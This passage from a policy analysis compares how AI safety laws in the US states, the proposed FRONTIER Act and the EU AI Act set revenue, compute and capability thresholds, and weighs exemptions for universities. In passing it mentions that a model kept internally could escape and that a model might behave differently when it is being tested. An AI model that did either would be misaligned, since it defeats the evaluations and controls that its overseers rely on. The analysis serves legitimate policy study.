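| FRONTIER Act, large | 10^26 | Over $50 million revenue **and** at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months, with affiliates | Transparency and incident reports; no false statements | Bill; Trahan is rewriting it |
| FRONTIER Act, very large | 10^26 | Over $5 billion revenue **and** at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months, with affiliates | The duties of a large developer, if it is one | As above |
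| Anthropic's framework | 10^25 | Over $500 million AI revenue **or** over $1 billion AI research spending a year | Nothing | Company proposal |
| Anthropic's draft bill | 10^25 | Unconfirmed; probably as in the framework | Unconfirmed | Leaked draft; Anthropic has promised revisions |

### Bills that ignore size

Some American proposals base their rules on a system's capabilities instead of its developer's finances. The strictest comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes that no "person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligent AI. It defines this as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A company that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty", and an individual up to 20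 years in prison.

The summary contains no exemption for universities, small companies or hospitals. This is consistent with a danger threshold, because a system that could overthrow a government is no safer in a university laboratory. The proposal's other main measure, a pause on "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency has written rules, could cause small organisations more trouble. The summary doesn't define that term, so the pause could stop a university's research on language models unless it is limited to the leading models.

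The final bill could still contain exemptions. The sponsors announced it on September 3 as "forthcoming legislation" (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*), and its full text wasn't yet public (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). Casar was still campaigning for the ban on November 30.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act also defines a frontier model by what it can do, according to King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*. The bill would give the federal government access to such models for security testing, but developers wouldn't need approval before release or have to fix any problems the tests found. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill introduced in the same week as the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to be able to slow or shut down their models. According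 to National Law Review, the Department of Homeland Security could then order a shutdown of systems capable of catastrophic harm.

The main weakness of revenue tests is that a developer with little revenue can own a dangerous model. Capability tests avoid this problem, though they require someone to measure the capability first. A small company always knows its revenue, but it may not know that its model exceeds the capability threshold until after training it.

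### Colorado's relief for small deployers and health care

Colorado's AI Act, which the governor signed in May 2024, imposes the other kind of duty, the kind that protects individuals. It covers AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans, housing or health care, regardless of compute. The act binds both the organisations that build these systems and those that use them.

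As signed, the act exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from running a risk management programme, completing impact assessments and publishing a statement about their high-risk systems. They still had to tell people that an AI system was involved in a decision, explain unfavourable decisions and offer an appeal.

To qualify for the relief, a deployer had to use the system as its developer intended, pass on the developer's impact assessment to consumers, and not train the system on its own data. A clinic with 30 staff could buy a scheduling tool and qualify, but would lose the relief if it fine-tuned the tool on its own patient records. This is better designed than a headcount test alone, because a developer's assessment may no longer be accurate once a customer has changed the system.

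A separate exemption covered health-care organisations of any size that were subject to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. It applied when their AI systems made recommendations that took effect only if a health-care provider acted on them, and the recommendations had to be of a kind "not considered to be high risk". Most of the act's duties concerned high-risk systems, so the exemption removed few of them. Another clause could relieve a hospital of more duties by exempting systems that a federal agency, such as the Food and Drug Administration, had approved or cleared.

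Colorado's legislature postponed the act in 2025 and took it up again in 2026, so a small business or hospital can't rely on the 2024 exemptions without checking the current text.

### The EU offers relief instead of exemption

A two-person company that sells a high-risk AI system in the European Union has the same basic duties as a multinational. The AI Act makes these duties cheaper for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which have fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. The staff and finances of partner and parent companies count towards these limits.

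SMEs can submit simplified technical documentation, and they pay lower fees when an outside body checks their system. They also get priority and usually free access to regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops and tests a system under a regulator's supervision before selling it. Regulators can't fine a company for breaking the Act while it is in the sandbox if it follows their guidance in good faith, but the company remains liable for harm to others.

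The rule on fines can make the largest difference. A company that breaches its duties for a high-risk system can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. The maximum is the higher of these figures for large companies and the lower for SMEs. An SME with a turnover of €10 million would therefore owe at most €300,000, rather than €15 million without the rule.

In the break-even formula, simpler documents and free sandboxes lower the fixed cost F, while the duty still prevents harm. Lower fines save money only for companies that don't comply, so they weaken the reason to comply.

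The 2026 Digital Omnibus extended much of this relief, including simpler documentation and the lower limit on fines, to small mid-caps. These are companies too large to be SMEs but with fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. A company that grows to 260 employees can now keep much of its lighter treatment, which eases the cliff effect that the German AI Association described, though there is now a cliff at 750 employees instead.

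The Omnibus also gave companies of every size more time. It postponed the duties for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as tools that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. It postponed those for AI built into regulated products, including many medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. The delay helps start-ups that need time to hire compliance staff, but it leaves patients and job applicants without the Act's protection for at least another year.

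The EU sets no financial threshold for general-purpose models. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and anyone who markets one must notify the Commission, assess and reduce that risk, and report serious incidents. In the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the lower cap on fines for small companies doesn't apply to these developers either, because a separate article governs their penalties.

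European and American lawmakers also mean different things by "small". A company with $450 million in revenue is far too large to qualify for the EU's relief but is exempt from the full duties in California, New York and Illinois.

### Four companies under every test

Four invented companies show how much depends on the choice of test.

**The laboratory** has no revenue and spends $3 billion a year on AI research. It has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations.

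**The advertising firm** earns $600 million a year from selling advertising space and nothing from AI. It has trained one model of the same size and spent $400 million on AI in the past three years.

**The start-up** has found a cheaper way to train models. It used 3 × 10^25 operations to train its model. The company earns $20 million and spends $100 million a year.

**The subsidiary** earns $30 million a year from AI and spends $200 million a year on it. Its model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. The company belongs to a group that earns $40 billion a year and spends $4 billion a year on AI.

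| | California, New York, Illinois | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework | EU, if it markets the model there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Laboratory** | Basic duties | Basic duties | Full duties | Systemic-risk duties |
| **Advertising firm** | Full duties | Basic duties | Nothing | Systemic-risk duties |
| **Start-up** | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Systemic-risk duties |
| **Subsidiary** | Full duties | Top tier, if group figures count | Nothing, if group figures don't count | Systemic-risk duties |

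The laboratory is the most worrying case. It spends more than enough to build a leading model, but without revenue it can't count as a large developer under the state laws or the FRONTIER Act. Only Anthropic's framework and the EU Act would require it to assess catastrophic risks. A company that gives its models away or keeps them for its own research could stay in this position for years.

State law imposes the full duties on the advertising firm because of revenue unrelated to AI. This has some logic, since the firm owns a frontier model and can afford to check it. But the laboratory could own an identical model, spend far more on improving it and have fewer duties.

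The start-up is exempt under every American test in the table. It uses too little compute to be covered by the state laws or the FRONTIER Act, so it would have no duties under them however rich it became. It uses enough compute to be covered by Anthropic's framework and is exempt only because of its finances. If its AI revenue rose from $20 million to $501 million, the full duties would apply. If it markets the model in the EU, it already has systemic-risk duties there.

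The subsidiary shows why lawmakers count affiliates. Its own revenue is far below $500 million, but the state laws treat it as large because the group's revenue is above that limit. The FRONTIER Act would put it in the top tier because the group earns $120 billion and spends $12 billion on AI over three years. Anthropic's framework doesn't mention affiliates, and the subsidiary's own figures fall below both of its financial thresholds.

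The FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate may be too narrow, however. Legal definitions usually cover companies that control one another "directly or indirectly", as California's does, but the bill covers only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes a parent that owns its laboratory directly. The subsidiary, with $90 million in revenue and $600 million in spending over three years, would then be assessed on its own and have only the basic duties. This is probably a drafting mistake, which Trahan could fix by adding a few words to her new version.

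The capability-based bills could regulate any of the four companies more strictly than the others. The Sanders-Casar ban would apply to the start-up and not the laboratory if only the start-up's model matched human abilities. Colorado's 2024 act would not cover any of the four models until somebody used it to make important decisions about people. If the advertising firm used its model to choose whom to hire, it would have duties under the act as both developer and deployer.

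### What "and" and "or" change

An "and" test covers a company only if its spending and revenue are both large, while an "or" test covers it if either one is. Anthropic's framework uses "or", so it covers the laboratory, which has large spending and no revenue. An "and" test would have exempted it.

But "and" and "or" can't simply be swapped, because the right amounts depend on which word the law uses. A developer with $17 million a year in revenue exceeds the FRONTIER Act's threshold of $50 million over three years. That threshold is so low that spending mostly determines who is in the large tier, and the revenue test exempts only developers with almost no sales. If Congress changed "and" to "or" and kept the amounts, nearly every frontier developer with a product to sell would become large, including the advertising firm.

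An "and" test can also be the stricter one. Suppose a developer above 10^26 operations earns $20 million and spends $400 million a year. It would be large under the FRONTIER Act, because over three years it earns $60 million and spends $1.2 billion. It would have no obligations under Anthropic's framework, because it is below both of the yearly limits.

The revenue test for the FRONTIER Act's top tier is much harder to meet, so a fast-growing company could avoid the licensed assessor for some time. A company with revenue of $200 million, $1 billion and $3.5 billion in three successive years would have a total of $4.7 billion, just under the limit, though it might have spent $30 billion on AI by then. State law, which uses revenue from the previous calendar year, would have treated it as large since the start of the third year.

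Which revenue counts matters as much as whether the test uses "and" or "or". Anthropic's framework exempts the advertising firm because it counts only AI revenue. If it counted gross revenue, the same "or" test would cover the firm. Companies that sell AI as part of something else would have to decide how much of their income comes from AI, and the framework doesn't explain how. If the advertising firm had used its model to place advertisements, a regulator could argue that all $600 million was AI revenue, while the firm would argue that its customers were paying for the advertising space.

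For catastrophic risk, an "or" test that includes spending fits the danger better than revenue alone or an "and" test, because a developer needs money, but not customers, to train a powerful model. The "or" test still misses the start-up if its cheaper method can produce a dangerous model for $100 million a year.

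## What should the threshold measure?

The start-up with the cheap training method escapes every American test because those tests use compute and money as proxies for danger, and its model needed little of either. To cover such a company, lawmakers need a different measure or a better way of combining the existing ones.

Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to begin with the rule's purpose. Revenue or headcount suits a rule meant to shield start-ups, test results suit a rule against the misuse of dangerous abilities, and the number of users suits a rule against disruption across society. They add three practical criteria: how early the quantity can be known, how hard it is to measure, and whether an outsider can verify it.

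Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, proposed that a good proxy should also track the risk closely, be hard to evade, let a company predict whether the law will cover it, and stay accurate as technology changes.

| Measure | When a developer can know it | How an outsider can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Fairly cheaply, from the records of the data centre |
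| Training cost | Before training, as a budget | From invoices for rented chips; less easily if the developer owns them |
| Revenue | At the end of the accounting period | Cheaply, from audited accounts |
| Research spending | As the bills arrive | From accounts, after settling what counts as AI research |
| Number of users | After release | From the usage records of a hosted model; hardly at all for a downloaded one |
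| Tested capability | After training, or partly during it | Expensively, with skilled testers and access to the model |
| Type of use | When a customer puts the model to work | By inspecting each customer |

Outside checks matter because companies have a reason to conclude that a law doesn't apply to them. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide whether it applied to them, and many did nothing.

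### What each measure gets wrong

**Training compute** tracks general ability fairly well, but models of different designs can reach the same ability with very different amounts of compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models, estimates undisclosed training compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, DeepSeek-V2, which had used 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, scored like a model that had used 4.6 × 10^24. Part of that gap is estimation error, since the method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model trained with a lot of compute may also lack a particular dangerous ability. Epoch suspects that Sora and Veo 2, which generate video, used more than 10^25 FLOP, but a video generator is little help in writing malware.

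**Training cost** tracks how much money a developer can raise. California's failed Senate Bill 1047 set a threshold of $100 million. At the chip price assumed earlier ($2 an hour), a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. If the price fell to $1, the same run would produce an identical model for $70 million, which is below the threshold.

**Revenue** tracks a company's ability to pay for compliance, but a revenue threshold takes effect late. The state laws use revenue from the previous calendar year, so a laboratory that launched its first product in January 2027 and earned $2 billion by December would not have the full duties until 2028.

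**Research spending** reflects how much effort a developer puts into AI, and it is the best financial measure for catastrophic risk. But depending on how a law defines it, the measure can penalise developers for spending on safety. The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the US House of Representatives, counts spending on security and evaluation as AI development. A developer that meets the bill's revenue requirement and has spent $980 million over three years could become "large" by spending another $30 million on safety tests.

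**The number of users** tracks how many people a faulty model can affect. The EU's Digital Services Act uses this measure for online platforms, which face extra scrutiny once they reach 45 million monthly users in the EU. The measure fails for catastrophic risks when a developer keeps a dangerous model for internal use, because the model can still escape even though it has no customers.

**Tested capability** comes closest of the seven to measuring the danger of catastrophe, though Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call it an imperfect proxy for risk. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* lists other factors that matter under the EU Act, including a model's access to tools, how its developer releases it, and whether users can remove its safeguards. A model that anyone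 can download is more dangerous than an identical copy in a locked data centre, even though both have the same test score.

**Type of use** is the best measure of harm to individuals, because a system that sorts job applicants can do more harm than one that sorts holiday photographs. It is a poor measure of catastrophic risk, because a model sold as a travel planner could also help someone make a pathogen, and that person won't declare the intended use.

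Lawmakers have a usable measure for harm to individuals, which the EU Act and Colorado's 2024 act already apply. But the best measure of catastrophic risk is available only after a model has been trained, which explains much of the appeal of compute limits despite their faults.

### How a fixed compute limit ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Suppose that a dangerous ability now requires C operations of training and that efficiency improves by a factor of r each year. After t years, it requires

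C / r^t

The requirement therefore takes log 10 / log r years to fall tenfold. The table starts with an ability that requires 10^26 operations, the limit in the American laws.

| Efficiency gain per year | Years until 10^25 is enough | Compute needed after one year | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
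| 16 times | 0.8 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^22 |

If developing an ability initially takes exactly the threshold amount, any gain in efficiency brings it below the threshold. The three rates only determine how quickly developers with smaller budgets can reach that ability.

The rates are assumptions chosen to cover a wide range, and the evidence for any particular value is indirect. *Beyond FLOPs*, a critique of compute limits by the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, cites Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. A single comparison of two designs can't establish how fast the whole field improves each year.

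The price of using models has fallen much faster. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Cheaper chips and competition between sellers also lower prices, so these figures don't measure training efficiency. But the hundredfold spread is a reason not to rely on one rate for every ability.

The fastest rate in the table is hard to believe over several years. After three years at 16 times a year, a run that once cost $140 million would cost about $34,000, even if chips got no cheaper. It might hold for a short time or for a narrow skill. But if the American limit of 10^26 was right at the start, even the slowest rate would make it ten times too high in about two years.

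### The lag of open-weight models

Some of the efficiency gain, such as that from distillation, depends on someone else having built the expensive model first. A compute limit may therefore cover the first developer to reach a dangerous ability and miss those who follow. The regulator then has some warning, and how much depends on how far the followers lag.

Open-weight models matter most here, because their developers can't withdraw them once people have downloaded them. Epoch's estimates allow a rough comparison with closed models. OpenAI released GPT-4, which took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, in March 2023. Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1-405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25, 16 months later, in July 2024. This lag in compute may differ from the lag in ability, and it may have changed since. Developers disclose too little about many newer models for anyone to repeat the comparison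 with confidence.

Suppose the lag is still 16 months and the first model with some dangerous ability used 10^26 operations. If efficiency improves threefold a year, an open-weight model would need about 2.3 × 10^25 operations to match that ability 16 months later, which is below the American limit but above the EU's. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, it would need about 9 × 10^24, which is below both. With a shorter lag, the open-weight model would need more compute and so be more likely to exceed a limit, but the regulator would have less time to respond.

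### Computing after training

A limit on training compute doesn't count the operations a computer performs when somebody uses the model. A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes several attempts. Trinity Large uses 13 billion parameters per token, so it performs about 2.6 × 10^10 operations for each token it writes, and a 1,000-token answer takes about 2.6 × 10^13. If a user lets it write 100,000 tokens of reasoning in each of 100 attempts, the total is 10,000 times higher. With an open-weight model, the user can do this without the developer knowing.

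The effect is large enough that Epoch doesn't infer the training compute of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 from their scores, which also reflect extra computing at the time of use. Weil and colleagues argue that training still matters, because a model with more training compute tends to perform better for the same effort per answer. Their argument supports using training compute to rank models. It gives less support to any fixed threshold, since a model below the limit can now do things that once required a model above it.

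Later training is easier to include. The FRONTIER Act adds any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to the compute of the original run. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations on the original model and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning would cross the limit. But the total excludes the compute its customers use to get better answers.

### What happens if the limit never rises

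The opposite worry is that a fixed limit will cover more and more ordinary firms. Epoch estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of four to six. At that pace, a limit set at the size of the largest training run would be a tenth of the largest run 17 months later. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, already five times the American limit and 50 times the European one.

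Nobody has published a reliable count of the models that now exceed these limits. Epoch's list, which stops around the middle of 2025, contains 33 models above 10^25, and Epoch mentions 22 more that might be. Only two of the 33, Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10^26), have estimates above 10^26. Eight others have no numerical estimate, so more than two may have been above 10^26 even then. If the Opus estimate is right, Grok 4 brings the total to at least three.

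There are only forecasts for more recent dates. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Its median projection by 2030 is 235, with scenarios ranging from 61 to 528. These figures count each large training run once and omit unannounced models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects between 103 and 306 foundation models above the EU's limit of 10^25 by the end of 2028.

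Some of these developers will be in other industries. Epoch's list already includes a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco, with training compute roughly estimated at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That would put it just above the EU limit but well behind the leading models of 2025. A similar company in 2029 might exceed 10^26 FLOP with an unremarkable model.

But a rising count doesn't prove that the limit is too low. If a model trained with 10^26 operations could help someone make a biological weapon in 2026, it won't become safe just because larger models exist in 2029. Better training methods would make a new model trained with the same number of operations more capable. The danger might also be greater when 200 developers can build such a model than it was when three could.

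Raising the limit makes sense if experience shows that models just above it are harmless, or if defences have improved enough to contain them. Weil and colleagues expect this to happen with some large systems. They also think a limit could plausibly be wrong in both directions at once, covering large harmless models while missing small dangerous ones. Moving the limit can't correct both errors, because raising it exempts more dangerous models and lowering it covers more harmless ones.

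A limit could instead move with the industry. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* defines a frontier model as one that was among the top ten by training compute when it was released. A law could use the same definition, or cover any model with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. Epoch's median projection has about 11 notable models in that range in 2030, a manageable number for a regulator. However, a developer couldn't be sure whether the law applied to it without knowing its rivals' compute. A moving limit also measures how a model's compute compares with its rivals', and a model ranked eleventh might be dangerous enough to need safeguards.

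### Who can change the limit

A fixed number is less of a problem if somebody can correct it. Weil and colleagues call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. They note that the final draft of Senate Bill 1047 allowed its definition to be updated only for inflation.

The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute limit and the amounts for revenue and spending. The Under Secretary would have to consider at least every two years whether to do so. Any change would take effect no earlier than 180 days after its publication, and only Congress could lower a threshold.

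This fits badly with the bill's own criteria. The Under Secretary must set each threshold to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the others, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. Yet those advances are the main reason to lower a compute limit. If a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations proved as dangerous as one trained with 10^26, the Under Secretary could publish that finding but would have no power to cover the model.

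A one-way rule does give small companies certainty, since no official can extend the law to them. Weil and colleagues recognise the fear of regulatory overreach but suggest addressing it more narrowly, with a clause that states the law's purpose and limits future changes. Congress could let the Under Secretary lower the threshold only for models that are the most advanced in some field or that substantially increase a named risk. The Under Secretary could then cover a cheap, dangerous model but not an invoice-sorting tool.

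California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to assess the definition of a frontier model by January 1, 2027, according to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn. The department must consider technological developments, scientific literature and international standards. It can recommend raising or lowering the threshold, but the legislature would have to enact the change.

The European Commission has the widest powers. It can raise or lower the 10^25-operation limit, and it can designate a single model below the limit as posing systemic risk. Its criteria include the model's parameters, training data, cost, energy use, benchmark results and reach. The Act presumes that reach is high once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A panel of independent scientists can also issue an alert about a model below the limit. If a developer trained a model with a dangerous ability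 using 5 × 10^24 operations, the Commission could act without new legislation.

A provider whose model exceeds the limit can also argue that the model poses no systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it gives detailed new reasons. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. A hospital or small company can check this list before downloading a model.

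Designation is slow and creates uncertainty. Each decision covers one model, so a rival model that reaches the same ability a month later needs its own decision. Developers below the limit also can't rule out having systemic-risk duties later. For catastrophic risk, these drawbacks seem acceptable, because the alternative in the American texts is to do nothing until a legislature acts.

### Compute first, tests second

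The EU's powers suggest that regulators could use compute to select models for testing, then base the duties on the test results. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute limits may work best as an inexpensive initial filter, and Weil and colleagues recommend adding capability tests because they track the risk more closely.

Such a law could work in three steps:

1. A developer that plans to exceed the compute limit notifies the regulator and protects the model against theft.
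2. Testers examine the model for dangerous abilities, such as planning a cyberattack or helping to make a weapon.
3. If the model exceeds the danger threshold, its developer has the full duties, whatever its revenue. If it doesn't, most duties end.

The duties in the first step can't wait for test results, because someone could steal the model while it is still in training. They also have to be light, since the filter will select many harmless models. American investment rules already get stricter as compute increases. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, the US Treasury requires notice of certain investments in Chinese AI systems above 10^23 operations and prohibits some above 10^25.

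This example uses invented costs to illustrate how much testing can save. Suppose that 300 models exceed 10^25, near the top of Kumar and Manning's forecast, and 15 of them are dangerous. If full duties cost $1 million per model each year, imposing them on all 300 costs $300 million a year.

Now suppose a yearly test costs $100,000 per model and flags 14 of the 15 dangerous models, along with 16 harmless ones. The tests cost $30 million and full duties for the 30 flagged models cost another $30 million, for a total of $60 million. Testing saves $240 million a year but leaves one dangerous model without safeguards.

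Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely the missed model is to cause a disaster and how much damage the disaster would do. If the chance is 1 percent each year, and the duties would have removed it, then missing the model costs as much as the tests save when the damage would be $24 billion. The tests are cheaper if the damage would be less than that, and imposing the full duties on everyone above the limit is cheaper if it would be more.

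Raman and colleagues recommend thresholds with a margin of safety because estimates are uncertain. Suppose a lower threshold catches all 15 dangerous models but also flags 60 harmless ones. The total cost rises by $45 million to $105 million, still about a third of the cost of regulating all 300 models. The extra spending is worthwhile if the model that the higher threshold would miss could do more than $4.5 billion in damage.

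These figures assume that a test result means the same thing everywhere, which isn't true yet. A tester who lets a model reason for a minute may miss what it can do in a day, so the law or the regulator would have to specify how much computing the test allows. It would also have to specify which tools and fine-tuning the test includes, since an attacker can add both. A model might also behave differently when it is being tested, which Raman and colleagues treat as a separate risk. Bommasani and colleagues point to testing by the American and British government AI institutes as a possible source of standards, but they leave open which evaluations are trustworthy enough.

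Current American proposals contain parts of this design in a different order. The FRONTIER Act requires a large developer to assess whether each of its frontier models has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. But the developer chooses the risk thresholds for that assessment, and the result doesn't change the developer's tier. Smaller developers are exempt from the assessment, so whether a developer has to test its models depends on its finances.

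The EU Act is closer to a two-stage law, since the Commission can use benchmark results to designate a model and can hear evidence that a large one is harmless. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission can also evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). But the compute presumption at 10^25 still settles most cases in advance.

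Testing can't find dangerous models below the filter, because nobody tests them. Lowering the filter from 10^25 to 10^24 would catch some of them, and because the tests are cheap, this would cost less than lowering a limit that triggers the full duties. If it brought in 700 more models in the example, testing them would cost another $70 million. For models below even the lower filter, the regulator would need a power like the EU's to designate models, along with reports from scientists, users or rival developers.

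A law could also lift the obligations on a model later. Weil and colleagues suggest exempting models that have not materially contributed to a particular risk after months of use. This is reasonable for frequent harms, where a few months provide plenty of evidence, but much less so for catastrophes. A model with a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe would have about a 99.5 percent chance of not causing one in its first six months, so a clean record would hardly distinguish it from a safe model.

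## Should university research be exempt?

Lawmakers have exempted academic research from AI safety laws in two ways. New York exempts universities while they are doing research, whereas the European Union exempts research by anyone until the result is released or put into use.

### New York's exemption for universities

New York's RAISE Act doesn't apply to accredited colleges and universities in New York state to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models, according to the New York State Senate's *Exceptions* page (2026). It also doesn't apply to the Empire AI consortium, a non-profit that runs a public supercomputing centre, or to the centre itself.

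The act exempts universities only "to the extent" that they are doing academic research. If a university trains a frontier model to study it and later sells access to it, the exemption covers the study but not the sale. The act doesn't define academic research, so it is unclear whether releasing the model for free would count.

The exemption applies only to universities "in New York state", a limit unrelated to danger. The act covers any frontier model that operates even partly in the state, so a university in Boston whose model runs in New York could have duties that a university in Manhattan with an identical model wouldn't.

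The exemption used to include a safeguard that stopped companies from avoiding the duties by buying a frontier model from an exempt university. Under the original text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), anyone who acquired all the intellectual property rights in a frontier model became its "large developer" and took on the duties.

The March 2026 amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the original text, including that rule, and put nothing similar in its place. Under the New York State Senate's *Definitions* page (2026), a frontier developer is now anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A company that only acquires a finished model, or fine-tunes one with much less computing power, doesn't clearly meet this definition.

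Large frontier developers must renew a disclosure statement whenever ownership of a frontier model changes, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* page (2026). But an exempt university that sells a model has no statement to renew, and the buyer needs one only if another model already makes it a large frontier developer.

State universities may not need the exemption. The act applies to a "person", which it defines as an individual, a company or "any other nongovernmental organization". A court could decide that this definition excludes a public body such as the State University of New York.

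California has no comparable clause, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* point out. A rich Californian university could count as a large frontier developer, because the state's $500 million revenue test isn't limited to income from selling AI.

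However, SB 53's definition of "deploy" gives all researchers some relief. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, and under the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), sharing a model with others mainly to develop or evaluate it isn't deployment. A university could train a frontier model and let other laboratories test it without publishing a report, though it would still have to tell the state about critical safety incidents. New York uses the same definition.

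### The EU's exclusion for research

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts other research, testing and development, including work on commercial products, until the system or model is placed on the market or put into service.

Neither article mentions universities. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (Wernick and Meding, 2025) reports that some commentators accept that a corporate unit such as Google Health can do scientific research in the Act's sense.

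The exclusions cover the systems that scientists study, but not every system they use. The Act still applies to a commercial chatbot when a physicist uses it to plan an experiment. It also applies to testing in real-world conditions. According to Wernick and Meding, researchers who test a high-risk system outside a laboratory or simulation need either a formal testing plan that meets the Act's conditions or a place in a regulatory sandbox.

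They are most worried about publication. Machine learning conferences encourage authors to post their code and models online. Article 2(6) mentions putting a system into service but not placing it on the market, and under the Act a free download can count as placing on the market. If so, a doctoral student who uploads a model that screens job applicants has the same duties as a company that sells one. She would need to manage the model's risks throughout its life, even after her funding ended.

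A good reply to this is that the definition Wernick and Meding rely on covers only supply "in the course of a commercial activity". A student who posts a model alongside a paper can argue that she isn't doing business, but her argument is weaker if a company sponsored the work and plans to use the model.

The Act also has lighter rules for open-source releases, but Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025) note in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation* that these don't apply to high-risk systems or models with systemic risk. The student's model would be high-risk, so her position depends on what "commercial" means.

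### Four arguments for an exemption

The EU Act justifies its exclusions on the grounds of freedom of science. If officials could stop research they thought dangerous, scientists might avoid controversial subjects, including some important ones. Most duties in the frontier laws don't have this effect. A professor who must protect a model against theft and report accidents can still choose what to study and publish what she finds.

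A restriction on publishing weights is more serious, because other scientists may need them to check a result. But anyone can also use published weights to run the model for any purpose. Academic freedom is therefore a much stronger reason to let scientists describe a dangerous model than to let them distribute it.

A more practical argument is that universities have too little computing power to build anything catastrophic. The table uses the same chip assumptions as the earlier cost estimates.

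| Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 1,000 chips | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 3 days | $140,000 |
| 10^24 | 1 month | $1.4 million |
| 10^25 | 9.5 months | $14 million |
| 10^26 | 8 years | $140 million |

A university with 1,000 chips would need about eight years to reach the computing limit in the American state laws. New York's exemption therefore frees few universities, if any, from duties they would otherwise have today. It matters only for a university that exceeds the limit, and such a university can no longer argue that it lacks computing power.

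A model made with little computing isn't necessarily weak, since a university can fine-tune or distil a powerful one. New York's original act covered distilled versions of frontier models if the computing for them cost more than $5 million. According to MultiState, the final act leaves distilled models out. A university that made a dangerous model by distillation would therefore have no duties under the act even if universities weren't exempt.

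Supporters of an exemption can also point to the public benefit of research. Universities give away much of what they learn, so they can't recover the cost of compliance from customers as a company might. A research group with a $500,000 grant that had to pay $200,000 for a safety audit might abandon a project worth millions to society.

But the public could keep both the project and the safeguard if the funder paid for the audit. If the project isn't worth another $200,000 to the funder, it may not be worth its risks either. A project's benefits are a reason to subsidise it, but they don't make its model less dangerous.

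Some university research is about AI safety, and it would be perverse for the law to discourage it. The American frontier laws mostly avoid this because they apply to whoever trains a model, so a university group that looks for dangerous behaviour in a company's model doesn't become its developer.

Lastly, universities already review the ethics of their research. The EU AI Act relies on this to some extent, since it expects research to follow recognised ethical and professional standards. Ethics review works fairly well for harm to individuals. For a trial of a diagnostic tool, an ethics committee will ask what happens if the tool misses a disease, whether patients have consented and who can stop the trial.

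Ethics review does much less to prevent catastrophes than to protect individuals. American review boards exist to protect the people who take part in a study, and under federal rules they are not supposed to consider the possible long-range effects of applying its results. Training a language model on published text usually involves no participants, so a board may never see the project. A law could accept ethics review in place of some duties that protect individuals, but it would need another safeguard against catastrophic misuse.

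The four arguments support exempting ordinary research below the danger threshold, and paying for compliance when a valuable project comes close to it. None of them justifies exempting a university whose model is above the threshold.

### Does the EU exclusion invite arbitrage?
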